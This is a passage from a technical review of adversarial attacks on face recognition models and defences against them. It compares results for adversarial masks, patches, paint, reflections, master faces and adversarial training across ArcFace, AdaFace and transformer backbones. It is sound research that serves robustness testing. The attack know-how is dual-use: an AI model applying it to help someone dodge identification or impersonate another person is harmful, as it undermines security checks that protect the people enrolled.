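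The size of the mask may be part of the reason. The mask's coloured grid covers about a quarter of the image before FACESEC fits it to the face, more than twice the area of the rectangles in the original DOA paper. But size cannot explain why FaceNet resisted masks better than it resisted the smaller glasses. A defence tested against one object on one backbone may therefore fail against another object or on another backbone.

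Another approach is to find the patch and cover it. In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) train a second network to locate patches of many shapes, and train the recognition model to recognize faces with parts missing. Unlike DOA, this defense has a separate detector, and they point out that an attacker who obtains it can target it too. They therefore add a step that alters the area the detector marks.

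### Separating the pattern from the covering

Any object that hides part of a face makes recognition harder, so a physical test needs a control with an ordinary object. Zolfi and colleagues tested an adversarial fabric mask against the same ArcFace model they had used to compute it, with 30 people walking down a corridor past a camera. The system recognised people in 74.8% of frames without a mask, 53.0% with a plain blue mask and 5.7% with the adversarial one. The plain mask accounts for about 22 percentage points of the drop, and the adversarial pattern for another 47.

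The system confirmed an identity only after recognising the person in seven out of ten frames. By that rule, the adversarial mask hid 29 of the 30 people, while the ordinary masks hid at most five.

Digitally replacing the adversarial mask with a plain blue one raised recognition from 5.7% to 57.3% of frames, about the same as for people who wore a physical blue mask. Zolfi and colleagues did not design their adversarial masks to overcome this defence, so an attacker who prepared for it might evade recognition more often.

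Covering part of the face without an adversarial pattern also affects some models more than others. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* pasted three kinds of patch onto foreheads in LFW photographs and measured how often a match failed.

| Forehead patch | ArcFace, ResNet-100 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
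| Adversarial pattern, computed on ArcFace | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Most of the failures on FaceNet do not require an adversarial pattern, since a piece of someone else's face works nearly as well, but attacks on ArcFace do require one. When ten people wore the printed patch, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The results omit the rates for the same people without a patch, so they do not show how much of the difference the patch caused.

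Patterns computed on margin-loss models can also transfer to commercial products. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) computed patches using ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace models together, then displayed them on a phone screen to a commercial face recognition camera. Two versions of the attack stopped the camera from identifying the user in 56% and 48% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. Each rate is a rough estimate because its 125 attempts involved only five volunteers.

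### From simulation to real faces

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how far a digital test overstates a physical attack. The researchers computed simple painted patterns for dodging, simulated them on LFW photographs with an image generator, and then painted them on 20 volunteers. With the strongest pattern, the average accuracy of ten models was 26% in the simulation but 80% on real faces. Part of the gap arose because the photographs of the painted volunteers had high quality and consistent lighting.

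The table shows accuracy with that pattern for three models trained on the same dataset and for two FaceNet models.

| Model | Simulated paint | Real paint |
|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 16.2% | 48.7% |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that the simulation generally preserves the models' ranking. It does show that FaceNet is weak, but it ranks IResNet50 as the most robust of the three IResNets, although IResNet50 is the least robust on real faces. Accuracy on real faces also does not rise steadily with depth. The paper gives the models' backbones and training data but not their losses, so it cannot be used to compare losses.

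The researchers tuned each model's threshold on unpainted photographs of the volunteers, which gave an average accuracy of 99.5%. The paint lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person, but often not enough to bring it below the threshold. A stricter system would have rejected more of the painted faces, and several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted.

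### When the ranking depends on what counts as success

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used a sheet of glass to reflect one person's face over another's, without optimizing the image against any model. The test covered 100 identities and used photographs on a laptop screen instead of live people. The table gives the share of video frames that each model accepted as the wrong person, averaged over reflections of different strengths.

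| Model | Any wrong person, FAR 5% | Intended person, FAR 5% | Any wrong person, FAR 1% | Intended person, FAR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.8% | 6.7% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.7% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| MagFace | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ArcFace is the most vulnerable model if any false match counts, because it often matched the blended face to a third person. If the attacker has to pass as the person in the reflection, buffalo_l and AdaFace are more vulnerable than ArcFace at both thresholds. The loss does not explain the difference between buffalo_l and ArcFace, since both use the ArcFace loss. Fitzsimmons and Czajka attribute it to buffalo_l's face detection and landmark steps, but the models' backbones and training data may also differ.

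MagFace accepted almost none of the attacks, which the researchers attribute to the way it handles image quality. But it rejected 14.8% of genuine comparisons when there was no attack, while the other models rejected none at a FAR of 5%. Its low false-match rates may therefore partly reflect poor recognition of these recaptured photographs.

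## Testing AdaFace and transformer backbones

AdaFace appeared in 2022, after RobFR and FACESEC. Transformer backbones for face recognition are even newer. KPRPE, a method that gives a vision transformer the locations of facial landmarks, dates to 2024, according to Kim and colleagues' history of the field.

Many attack studies still use older targets. Parlayıcı and colleagues describe a standard set of four networks in privacy research (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace), which includes neither AdaFace nor a transformer. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which one team used a transformer, but only to clean each image before an IRSE50 model processed it.

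There appears to be no published white-box test of AdaFace's minimum perturbation. Experiments on other questions have included AdaFace models, but their results need careful interpretation. For example, Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not optimise their reflected faces against any model, so their results provide little evidence of how well AdaFace resists an optimised attack.

### AdaFace in the de-identification study

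Rosberg and colleagues also used AdaFace when they attacked software that replaces faces with synthetic ones. They used it as a surrogate for computing attacks and as one of the models that checked whether the synthetic face still matched the original person. The software uses ArcFace to extract identity.

The table shows how often the faces matched, averaged over ten attacks that range from PGD to simulated fog and snow. Each attack took 50 gradient steps. The faces came from FaceForensics++, a video dataset, and the thresholds came from random pairs in VGGFace2. The thresholds appear to be cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity).

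| Evaluation model | FAR | Distance threshold | Attack computed on ArcFace | On CosFace | On AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.1% | 0.76 | 21.9% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| ArcFace | 0.01% | 0.69 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| ArcFace | 0.001% | 0.62 | 8.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| AdaFace | 0.1% | 0.80 | 26.7% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| AdaFace | 0.01% | 0.75 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| AdaFace | 0.001% | 0.70 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

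AdaFace only evaluates the software's output here, and a match means that it recognised the original person, so its higher rates do not mean that it is easier to attack. If the rates measured attacks on AdaFace, images computed on AdaFace should produce the most matches, but images computed on CosFace produce more (10.9% compared with 8.9%), presumably because they mislead the software's ArcFace model more.

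The thresholds may explain much of the difference between the two evaluation models. At a FAR of 0.001%, AdaFace and ElasticFace share the loosest threshold (0.70) of the four margin-loss models considered here, and both match about 14% of faces. ArcFace matches 8.7% at a threshold of 0.62, and CosFace matches 5.2% at 0.60. The paper's main text doesn't give AdaFace's backbone or training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the loss alone.

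In the study, attacks computed on AdaFace as a surrogate mislead ArcFace almost as often as attacks computed on CosFace. AdaFace's adaptive margin therefore doesn't seem to make its gradients very different from those of other margin-loss models.

### Master faces

A master face is a face that matches many different people. Nazari (2026), in *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security*, searched for such faces in six models, including two trained with AdaFace. The search began with embeddings, before any image existed. Given the embeddings e_1 to e_n of the people on file, it looked for a point x of length one that solves

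maximise the number of e_i with ‖x − e_i‖ ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold, here a plain Euclidean distance. Nazari took one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in LFW, divided their embeddings into nine clusters and ran an evolutionary search on each. Coverage is the share of all the people whom at least one of the nine resulting points matches.

The table gives coverage for two ways of cropping the face and two thresholds. The angles are the strict and loose thresholds with RetinaFace.

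| Loss | Backbone | Thresholds | MTCNN, strict | RetinaFace, loose | RetinaFace, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | IResNet100 | 68.9° / 78.2° | 47.2% | 24.6% | 0.23% |
| ArcFace | IResNet100 | 68.9° / 76.8° | 45.7% | 21.4% | 0.45% |
| AdaFace | IResNet101 | 72.0° / 79.1° | 32.3% | 22.5% | 0.37% |
| AdaFace | ViT-Base | 71.6° / 77.4° | 6.6% | 28.8% | 2.4% |

Both thresholds are meant to give a FAR of 0.1%. But each part of the LFW test has only 300 different-person pairs, so its FAR can't fall between 0% and 0.33%. The strict threshold allows no false accepts, and the loose one allows about one per part. With RetinaFace, using the strict threshold instead of the loose one raises the false rejection rate by at most 0.1 percentage points for these four models.

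Some geometry shows why a few degrees matter so much. If N embeddings have an average cosine of ρ with one another, the point in the middle of the group has an average cosine with them of

c = √( (1 + (N − 1)·ρ) / N )

For a large group, c is close to √ρ. CosFace's loose threshold is a cosine of 0.20, so ρ needs to be only about 0.04 for the middle point to match roughly half of the group. At the strict threshold, ρ must be about 0.13. People who look only slightly alike can therefore share a master face at the loose threshold but not at the strict one.

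Even with the strict threshold, the search almost always found one point that matched any two, three or four randomly chosen people. The same formula casts doubt on Nazari's conclusion that this is a structural weakness better models could remove. If four embeddings are perpendicular to one another, ρ is 0 and the middle point is 60 degrees from each, well inside every threshold in the table. To rule out a shared point for even two people at a threshold of 69 degrees, a model would have to place them more than 138 degrees apart. No model could place every pair among three people that far apart, because three directions can't all be more than 120 degrees apart.

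The result for four people also shows that the strict coverage figures are too low. Nine points that each match a different group of four would cover 36 people, or 0.63% of the dataset. The main search found lower coverage than that for CosFace, ArcFace and the convolutional AdaFace model, so the small differences between these three may only reflect how well the search worked.

AdaFace on IResNet101 has clearly lower coverage than ArcFace and CosFace with MTCNN crops, but falls between them in both RetinaFace settings. The other AdaFace model, a transformer, has the lowest coverage of the four models with MTCNN and the highest with RetinaFace. Nazari took the models from different public collections and doesn't give their training data, so these differences can't be attributed to the loss or the backbone alone.

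These coverage figures depend on where the embeddings lie and how loose the threshold is, so they don't measure resistance to pixel changes. Two models with identical embeddings for the LFW photographs would get the same score even if one were far more sensitive to small changes.

Nazari's second step changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph, using the model's gradients to move the image's embedding towards each master point. With MTCNN crops, the finished images covered 29.8% of people for AdaFace on IResNet101 and 5.8% for the transformer, nearly as much as the master points themselves. The perturbation budget was 0.25, or about 64 of 256 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The results show that an attack on AdaFace is possible with a budget this large, but not how small a change would be enough.

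An attacker also needs a model very similar to the target. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) tested six recognition models and found that master faces made with one model worked little better against another than ordinary photographs of strangers.

### The length of AdaFace's vectors

AdaFace uses the length of v, the vector before scaling, only to set the margin during training. An attacker who alters a photograph later cannot influence that margin. In the finished system, changing the length of v without changing its direction doesn't affect the match score.

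Length could still affect how easily v turns. A sideways shift of 5 units turns a vector of length 20 by 14 degrees, but one of length 10 by 27 degrees. If AdaFace produces shorter vectors for blurred photographs, those photographs might be easier to attack, although the same pixel change might shift their vectors less. The other normalised losses could have the same weakness.

The length becomes a target in its own right if the system also uses it as a quality check. Suppose the system rejects any photograph for which v is shorter than some limit ℓ. An impersonator then has to solve

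minimise D(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖v(x′)‖ ≥ ℓ

The extra condition on the length of v makes the attack harder, but an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the length too. The check may even help a dodger, because shortening v until the system discards the photograph also prevents a match. A system that averages unscaled vectors from several video frames has a different weakness, because a frame with a longer v has more influence on the result. Testers should attack length and direction together in such systems.

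### Attacks on transformer face models

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* provides the most informative face-specific result. It attacks a vision transformer that uses KPRPE and was trained with AdaFace on WebFace12M. The attack generates a face that looks different from the target person, for example by having another gender, but that the model still matches to them.

To do this, the attacker collects embeddings of faces that share an attribute and finds 100 main directions among them. Projecting the target's embedding onto these directions gives the closest embedding that should still have the attribute. For a random embedding in 512 dimensions, the expected cosine between the original and the projection is about

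√(100 / 512) = 0.44

which corresponds to 64 degrees, inside the thresholds of all three models in the test. A second network then turns the projected embedding into a photograph.

The attacker prepared the faces on an ArcFace model with a ResNet-100 backbone, trained on Glint360K, then tested them on two other models. The table shows success rates on LFW. An attack succeeded if the new face matched the target and had the intended attribute. In the last column, the attacker also used the transformer's similarity scores for 100 prepared faces.

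| Attribute of the new face | ArcFace, ResNet-100 (attacker's model) | ArcFace, Inception-ResNet-101 | AdaFace, transformer | AdaFace, transformer, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 95.8% | 94.3% | 82.4% | 97.3% |
| Female | 91.3% | 89.2% | 77.1% | 93.3% |
| White | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Black | 96.4% | 95.2% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Asian | 83.5% | 81.8% | 68.0% | 73.8% |

The transformer resists these transfer attacks better than the second ArcFace model for every attribute. Their LFW thresholds, 76.9 and 77.2 degrees, are too close to explain the difference. The second ArcFace model shares its loss and a residual convolutional design with the attacker's surrogate model, while the transformer shares neither. The transformer was also trained on different data, WebFace12M rather than WebFace4M. Its advantage may therefore come from being unlike the surrogate, and much of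 that advantage disappears once the attacker can use the transformer's scores.

The same paper tests PGD attacks that make small pixel changes. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, white-box attacks succeeded on 99.8% of LFW images and transfer attacks on 87.6%. The paper doesn't name the two models, so the results can't be attributed to the transformer. Shapira and colleagues' *StyleAT* also tests a vision transformer, but with too few pairs to detect small differences between backbones.

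### Evidence from image classification

Research on ordinary image classifiers offers more controlled comparisons, though classifiers choose between fixed labels rather than comparing two embeddings. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them within each layer, whereas a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods and combines them over successive layers. Some early studies concluded that this difference made transformers more robust.

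Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust*, attribute many of the early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. They describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which convolutional networks did as well as or better than transformers under PGD when the two types were matched in size and training. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) also cites a comparison that found the two types similarly robust under a common training setup.

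The training method can matter more than the type of network. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tests networks trained on unlabelled images. Under one mild PGD setting, the ViT-B transformer keeps 45.1% accuracy and the ResNet 42.4% when both are trained with the MoCoV3 method. When both are trained with DINO, the ViT-B keeps 57.9% and the ResNet 25.7%. Under a harsher setting, all four accuracies fall below 9%.

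The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking. According to *MIMIR* (2023), one earlier study found ResNets more robust than transformers of the same size under FGSM, but less robust under PGD. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) found that transformers looked more robust under query attacks designed for convolutional networks, but not always under an attack designed for transformers.

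*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found white-box attacks on transformers extremely effective. Mondal and Jagtap summarise its transfer results, reporting that images that fool a convolutional network often fail to fool a transformer, and vice versa. They attribute this to convolutional networks relying more on local texture and transformers more on overall structure.

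If face models behave the same way, a transformer will look robust whenever all the surrogates are convolutional, as they are in most transfer studies on faces. A fair test needs at least one transformer among the surrogates.

### An experiment to settle AdaFace's place

Researchers would have to train new models to find out whether AdaFace's loss affects robustness. They could train an IResNet50 backbone on one public dataset, once each with AdaFace, ArcFace, CosFace and normalised softmax. Every model should have the same scale, training schedule and face alignment. Researchers should apply the random cropping, blurring and recolouring from AdaFace's original training to all of the models or none.

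Training another AdaFace model with h set to 0 in the loss formula would isolate the effect of the adaptive margin. This setting makes the quality indicator 0 for every image, which turns the loss into CosFace with a margin of 0.4. Any consistent difference between this model and ordinary AdaFace would come from the use of image quality.

Each loss needs several training runs with different random seeds. RobFR's AM-Softmax and CosFace models, which have the same formula, differ by 0.37 levels in dodging. If that gap came entirely from chance, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.26 levels, and five runs per loss could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 levels. If the standard deviation were 0.05, five runs could detect a difference of about 0.07. A few trial runs with one loss would show how many runs each loss needs.

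The researchers should set each model's threshold at the same measured FAR, for example 0.1%, using pairs outside the attack test. They could then use BIM and C&W to measure the minimum perturbation needed for dodging and impersonation, with the same pairs for every model.

Two further measurements would help explain any difference. The first is how many degrees each attack turns the embedding at a fixed budget. Parlayıcı and colleagues use a similar measure, the change in cosine, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The second is the minimum perturbation for sharp and blurred photographs separately, since AdaFace treats them differently in training. The photographs should be sorted using a separate quality measure, because sorting by the length of v would produce different groups for each model.

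A second series could test transformers by training a ViT and an IResNet of similar size, each with ArcFace and with AdaFace, again with several runs per combination. The four combinations would show whether the effect of the loss depends on the backbone. Transfer attacks on every target should use the same outside surrogates, half of them convolutional and half transformers.

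## Training a model to resist attack and counting the cost

Adversarial training raises a model's median minimum perturbation by eight levels or more, while changing the loss or the backbone of a standard model moves it by less than one. In RobFR, adversarial training raises the median perturbation needed to dodge the ArcFace model on IResNet50 from 1.72 levels to 9.89, and the median needed for impersonation from 1.25 to 11.42. It also lowers clean accuracy on LFW from 99.7% to 87.7%, which raises the number of errors on 6,000 unaltered pairs from about 18 to about 740.

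### An attack inside the training loop

Standard training shows the network a batch of photographs, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to lower it. Adversarial training adds an attack before the adjustment:

1. In the inner attack, the training program searches for the pixel changes within a budget that raise the current network's loss the most.
2. In the outer update, it computes the loss on the altered photographs and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

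The next batch meets a slightly different network, so the program has to compute new changes for it. Written as one problem, with η_i for the change to photograph x_i, this is

minimise over ω and W: (1/n) Σ_i max L(f(x_i + η_i), y_i, W) over all η_i with ‖η_i‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the backbone, ω its weights, W the class centres, y_i the person in the photograph and L the training loss. Yang and colleagues solve the inner problem with nine steps of PGD, following the gradient of L instead of the embedding distance. They set the budget ε to 8 levels and the step size to 1 level. Each step needs one pass forward and backward through the network, and the outer update needs another, so each photograph takes about ten passes instead of one.

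Training with an attack that takes less computation can leave a model with almost no protection against a stronger one. In *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, Zhong and Deng (2019) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using images altered by the single-step attack FGSM. The network then classified 99.9% of FGSM images correctly, slightly more than for clean images, but only 3.1% of images altered by the iterative attack BIM. It had learned to infer the correct label from traces that FGSM leaves in the image, a problem known as label leaking.

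Even a good inner attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss. As *Lipschitz Thinking* points out, training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness. Testers can measure the finished model's robustness only against existing attacks.

For face recognition, the inner attack also differs from the attack a tester will use. The inner attack moves a photograph's embedding away from the class centre of a person in the training set. The tester's attack moves the embedding of someone outside the training set towards or away from that of a single reference photograph. Robustness therefore has to carry over from the training task to the test task, just as clean accuracy does.

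### TRADES

In the basic method, the network never sees an unaltered photograph. TRADES, the other method in RobFR, uses both versions of each image and splits the loss in two:

L = CE(p(x), y) + β · CE(p(x*), p(x))

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the unaltered image x, x* is the altered image, and CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and a target. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is lowest when the altered image produces the same probabilities as the clean one, even if the most probable person is the wrong one. The inner attack searches for an altered image that raises this second term, so it doesn't need the correct label. A larger β makes predictions more stable under attack but lowers clean accuracy.

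### RobFR's adversarially trained models

Yang and colleagues combined adversarial training with each of the five losses in their controlled series. They don't name the loss for the two models they call "PGD-AT" and "TRADES", but both are almost certainly plain softmax models, because every margin loss has its own entry. Each table cell gives the value for standard training and then for adversarial training. The BIM columns are ℓ∞ medians and the C&W columns are ℓ2 medians, both in levels.

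| Loss and method | Clean accuracy | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation | C&W, dodging | C&W, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% / 91.3% | 1.66 / 10.34 | 1.41 / 10.23 | 0.78 / 2.06 | 0.71 / 2.14 |
| Softmax, TRADES | 99.6% / 91.0% | 1.66 / 10.59 | 1.41 / 10.30 | 0.78 / 2.38 | 0.71 / 2.51 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% / 88.9% | 1.50 / 9.88 | 1.25 / 12.69 | 0.70 / 1.43 | 0.63 / 1.93 |
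| AM-Softmax | 99.2% / 85.0% | 1.41 / 9.88 | 0.92 / 10.64 | 0.74 / 2.00 | 0.49 / 2.41 |
| CosFace | 99.7% / 86.2% | 1.78 / 9.83 | 1.09 / 10.02 | 0.85 / 1.96 | 0.55 / 2.16 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% / 87.7% | 1.72 / 9.89 | 1.25 / 11.42 | 0.81 / 1.86 | 0.62 / 2.35 |

Every ℓ∞ median is above the training budget of 8 levels, so an attacker with that budget fails on more than half of the pairs. The gain is far larger than any from RobFR's input transformations under BIM.

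Adversarial training helps much less against ℓ2 attacks. For ArcFace, it multiplies the dodging median by 5.7 under BIM with an ℓ∞ budget but only by 2.3 under C&W, an ℓ2 attack. The perturbations used in training changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. An ℓ2 attack can change a few values by far more, and the network was never trained against such changes.

SphereFace's impersonation median of 12.69 may overstate the change an attacker needs. Under ℓ2, the median change needed to impersonate someone on this model is 6.79 levels with FGSM, 2.34 with BIM and 1.93 with C&W. FGSM therefore needs 3.5 times as much change as C&W, compared with 1.8 times for the softmax model. When a better search helps this much, the gradient at the starting image is a poor indicator of the smallest successful change, and 20 steps of BIM may not have found the smallest ℓ∞ change either. SphereFace has the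 highest impersonation median under BIM but the lowest under C&W.

The C&W attack needs 16% to 17% larger changes to fool the model trained with TRADES than the one trained with the basic method, while TRADES lowers clean accuracy by only 0.3 points relative to the basic method. That is a good trade-off, though the comparison covers only one model for each method.

### Did the training data also differ?

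Yang and colleagues trained the adversarial models on CASIA-WebFace, which has about 490,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and the standard models on the much larger MS-Celeb-1M. Part of the 12-point loss in ArcFace's clean accuracy could therefore come from the smaller dataset.

Zhong and Deng's results suggest that the dataset accounts for little of the gap. They used standard training to train ArcFace models with a ResNet-50 backbone on both collections. The CASIA-WebFace model scored 99.5% on LFW, and the one trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, with 3.8 million photographs, scored 99.7%. If the same difference applied in RobFR, the dataset would account for 0.2 of the 12 points.

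A small dataset may well hurt adversarial training more than standard training, because the network has to learn from both the faces and the attacks on them. Measuring this would require repeating the adversarial training on MS-Celeb-1M, which no published study seems to have done for the whole series of losses.

The training data can't explain the gain in robustness, because all 15 of RobFR's standard models, including the four that other groups trained, have dodging medians between 1.06 and 1.78 levels under BIM.

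### The cost at a working threshold

A clean accuracy of 87.7% overstates how well such a system would work in practice, because it comes from the threshold that maximises accuracy on LFW, and no operator could use that threshold with these models. An appendix to *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports how four of the adversarially trained models in RobFR's code library perform at a FAR of 0.1%. The accuracies in the last column follow from the rates beside them, because half of the LFW pairs show the same person.

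| Model | Threshold at FAR 0.1% | TAR at FAR 0.1% | Threshold for best accuracy | TAR there | FAR there | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, PGD | 53.8° | 38.9% | 69.1° | 84.2% | 7.2% | 88.5% |
| CosFace, PGD | 61.1° | 28.5% | 74.9° | 84.0% | 9.7% | 87.2% |
| ArcFace, TRADES | 23.4° | 12.8% | 38.3° | 59.5% | 16.6% | 71.5% |
| CosFace, TRADES | 39.8° | 51.9% | 47.3° | 88.5% | 8.7% | 89.9% |

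At its best LFW threshold, the ArcFace model trained with PGD accepts 7.2% of strangers, about 145 times the limit for the EU's Entry/Exit System. At a FAR of 0.1%, it rejects 61% of genuine pairs. By comparison, the standard ArcFace model tested on IJB-C accepts 95.6% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.01%. The percentages in the table are imprecise, since a FAR of 0.1% on LFW depends on three pairs of strangers, but these models would be unusable at a border gate even after allowing for any plausible error.

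The stricter threshold also changes the robustness figures. RobFR's median covers all pairs, including genuine pairs that the model already rejects, which need no perturbation. With a TAR of 38.9%, the model rejects more than half of the genuine pairs, so the median minimum perturbation for dodging is zero. The same is true of the PGD-trained CosFace model and the TRADES-trained ArcFace model. Someone who wants to avoid a watchlist match usually doesn't need an attack. Impersonation, however, requires a larger perturbation than the published 11.42 levels.

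An operator worried only about impersonation could still consider such a model, for example as a second check on rare, high-value transactions, but most customers would then need another way to prove who they are.

### What the training does to the embeddings

The same table shows where the robustness comes from. The linear estimate divides the angular gap by the sensitivity. The worked example for standard ArcFace used a gap of 34 degrees and a sensitivity of 20 degrees per level.

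In the PGD-trained ArcFace model, fewer than half of the genuine pairs are separated by 53.8 degrees or less, so the typical pair is less than 15.3 degrees inside the 69.1-degree threshold. If an attacker needs 9.89 levels to cross that gap, the model's sensitivity is at most about 1.5 degrees per level. Adversarial training has made the model less than a tenth as sensitive as the one in the worked example, but it has also cut the gap to less than half the size. The gain in robustness comes entirely from the lower sensitivity, and the smaller gap causes the errors on clean photographs.

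The two TRADES models show most clearly how strangers' embeddings move closer together. In a standard model, they are typically close to 90 degrees apart, but in the TRADES-trained CosFace model, 8.7% of pairs of strangers are within 47.3 degrees. An embedding that barely changes when pixels change slightly may also differ too little between two faces. An adversarially trained model therefore needs its own threshold. A threshold of 74 degrees suits standard ArcFace, but it would match a great many strangers in the TRADES-trained CosFace model.

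### Do margins help adversarial training or hinder it?

Two papers with overlapping authors seem to conflict on margins. In RobFR, the plain softmax model has the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training, 2.4 points above SphereFace and 6.3 above AM-Softmax. Yet Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, had argued that the components of modern face losses improve adversarial training for ordinary image classifiers.

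Hypersphere embedding combines three of those ingredients: scaling v to length one, scaling the class centres to length one, and CosFace's margin. Pang and colleagues give a separate reason for each:

- **Scaling v** keeps the inner attack from wasting effort. When the scores have no added constants, lengthening or shortening v can't change which class comes first. An attack on unscaled scores still spends part of its budget on the length. Scaling also gives difficult images, including the attacked ones, more weight in training.
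- **Scaling the class centres** stops some of them from growing much longer than others. Attacks tend to turn an image into a similar class, such as a dog into a cat, which makes the training examples unbalanced.
- **The margin** asks for more angular separation between classes, as the margin in a support vector machine does.

A direct test supports the point about wasted effort. Two steps of PGD against a classifier with standard training lowered its accuracy to 50.4% without scaling and to 33.8% with it. Pang and colleagues also found that training with three-step attacks and hypersphere embedding produced a more robust model than training with seven-step attacks alone.

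Their main results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with attacks limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The table gives the accuracy under different attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Adaptive PGD, 20 steps | Adaptive PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | – | – |
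| With hypersphere embedding | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 55.25% | 52.54% |

Hypersphere embedding gains 5.4 points against ordinary 20-step PGD. An adaptive attack that follows the gradient of the training loss, including its scale and margin, reduces the gain to 1.3 points. With 500 steps, the adaptive attack reduces the gain from 6.0 points to 0.9. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from testing with an attack that didn't use the training loss.

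The margin also adds little to the headline figure. Under ordinary PGD with 20 steps, scaling v alone gave 54.46%, scaling the centres alone gave 53.93%, and doing both gave 58.95%. Adding the margin raised this by 0.4 points, to 59.36%. With TRADES, a suitable margin added about 2 points. The paper's evidence for margins is much weaker than its evidence for scaling. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) keeps the same construction and adds terms that act on the angles.

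RobFR's evidence against margins is not strong either. If the loss made no difference, the softmax model would still come first among the five models one time in five. AM-Softmax and CosFace share a formula, but their clean accuracies after adversarial training differ by 1.2 points. Softmax leads the other four models by two to five times that much, so an effect of the loss is plausible but not established. The plain softmax model also lacks scaling, so even a real effect could come from the scaling instead of the margin.

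The softmax model's C&W medians add up to 4.20 levels, so it is about as robust as ArcFace (4.21) and slightly more robust than CosFace (4.12). This is evidence against one possible explanation for its smaller loss of clean accuracy, which is that without scaling, the inner attack used in training was less efficient and therefore weaker. Training against a weaker attack would reduce clean accuracy less, but it should also make the model less robust.

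A better explanation is that a large margin is too hard to meet when images are under attack. Adversarial training leaves images far from their class centres, where a margin adds a lot to the loss, as the earlier example of an image 60 degrees from its centre showed. Pang and colleagues separated ten classes with a scale of 15 and a margin of 0.2. Face models typically use a scale of 64 and a margin of 0.35 or 0.5, and those trained on CASIA-WebFace have to separate more than ten thousand people.

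The TRADES models fit this explanation. Changing from PGD to TRADES raises CosFace's accuracy from 87.2% to 89.9% but lowers ArcFace's from 88.5% to 71.5%. The 17-point drop suggests that training failed to converge, and ArcFace penalises badly placed images more heavily than CosFace does. A smaller margin, or one that grows during training, might avoid the problem. Training CosFace with its margin set to zero and all other settings unchanged would show how much of the loss in accuracy the margin causes.

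### Fine-tuning against attacks on the embedding

Zhong and Deng placed a margin somewhere else. Their method, margin-based triplet embedding regularisation (MTER), starts from a finished ArcFace model and trains it further. The inner attack is an impersonation attack on the embedding, much like the one a tester would use. It takes a source photograph x_s and a photograph x_t of someone else, and looks for a small change Δ that moves the source's embedding towards the target's:

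minimise ‖E(x_s + Δ) − E(x_t)‖² over all Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < ε

The outer update then adds a penalty to the ArcFace loss:

R = max( 0, m + ‖E(x_s + Δ) − E(x_s)‖² − ‖E(x_s + Δ) − E(x_t)‖² )

The penalty is zero only if the attacked photograph stays closer to its own original than to the target, by at least the margin m. If the source and target embeddings are perpendicular, the attack can turn the photograph's embedding 41 degrees towards the target before the penalty begins when m = 0.2, but only 15 degrees when m = 1.4. Unlike the margins in ArcFace and CosFace, this one directly limits how far a small change in the pixels may turn the embedding.

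Zhong and Deng tested the method by using all 13,233 LFW photographs to impersonate each of five target people, with thresholds set at a FAR of 0.1%. They compared MTER with ordinary fine-tuning on adversarial images from the same embedding attack. The table shows how often the iterative attack succeeded.

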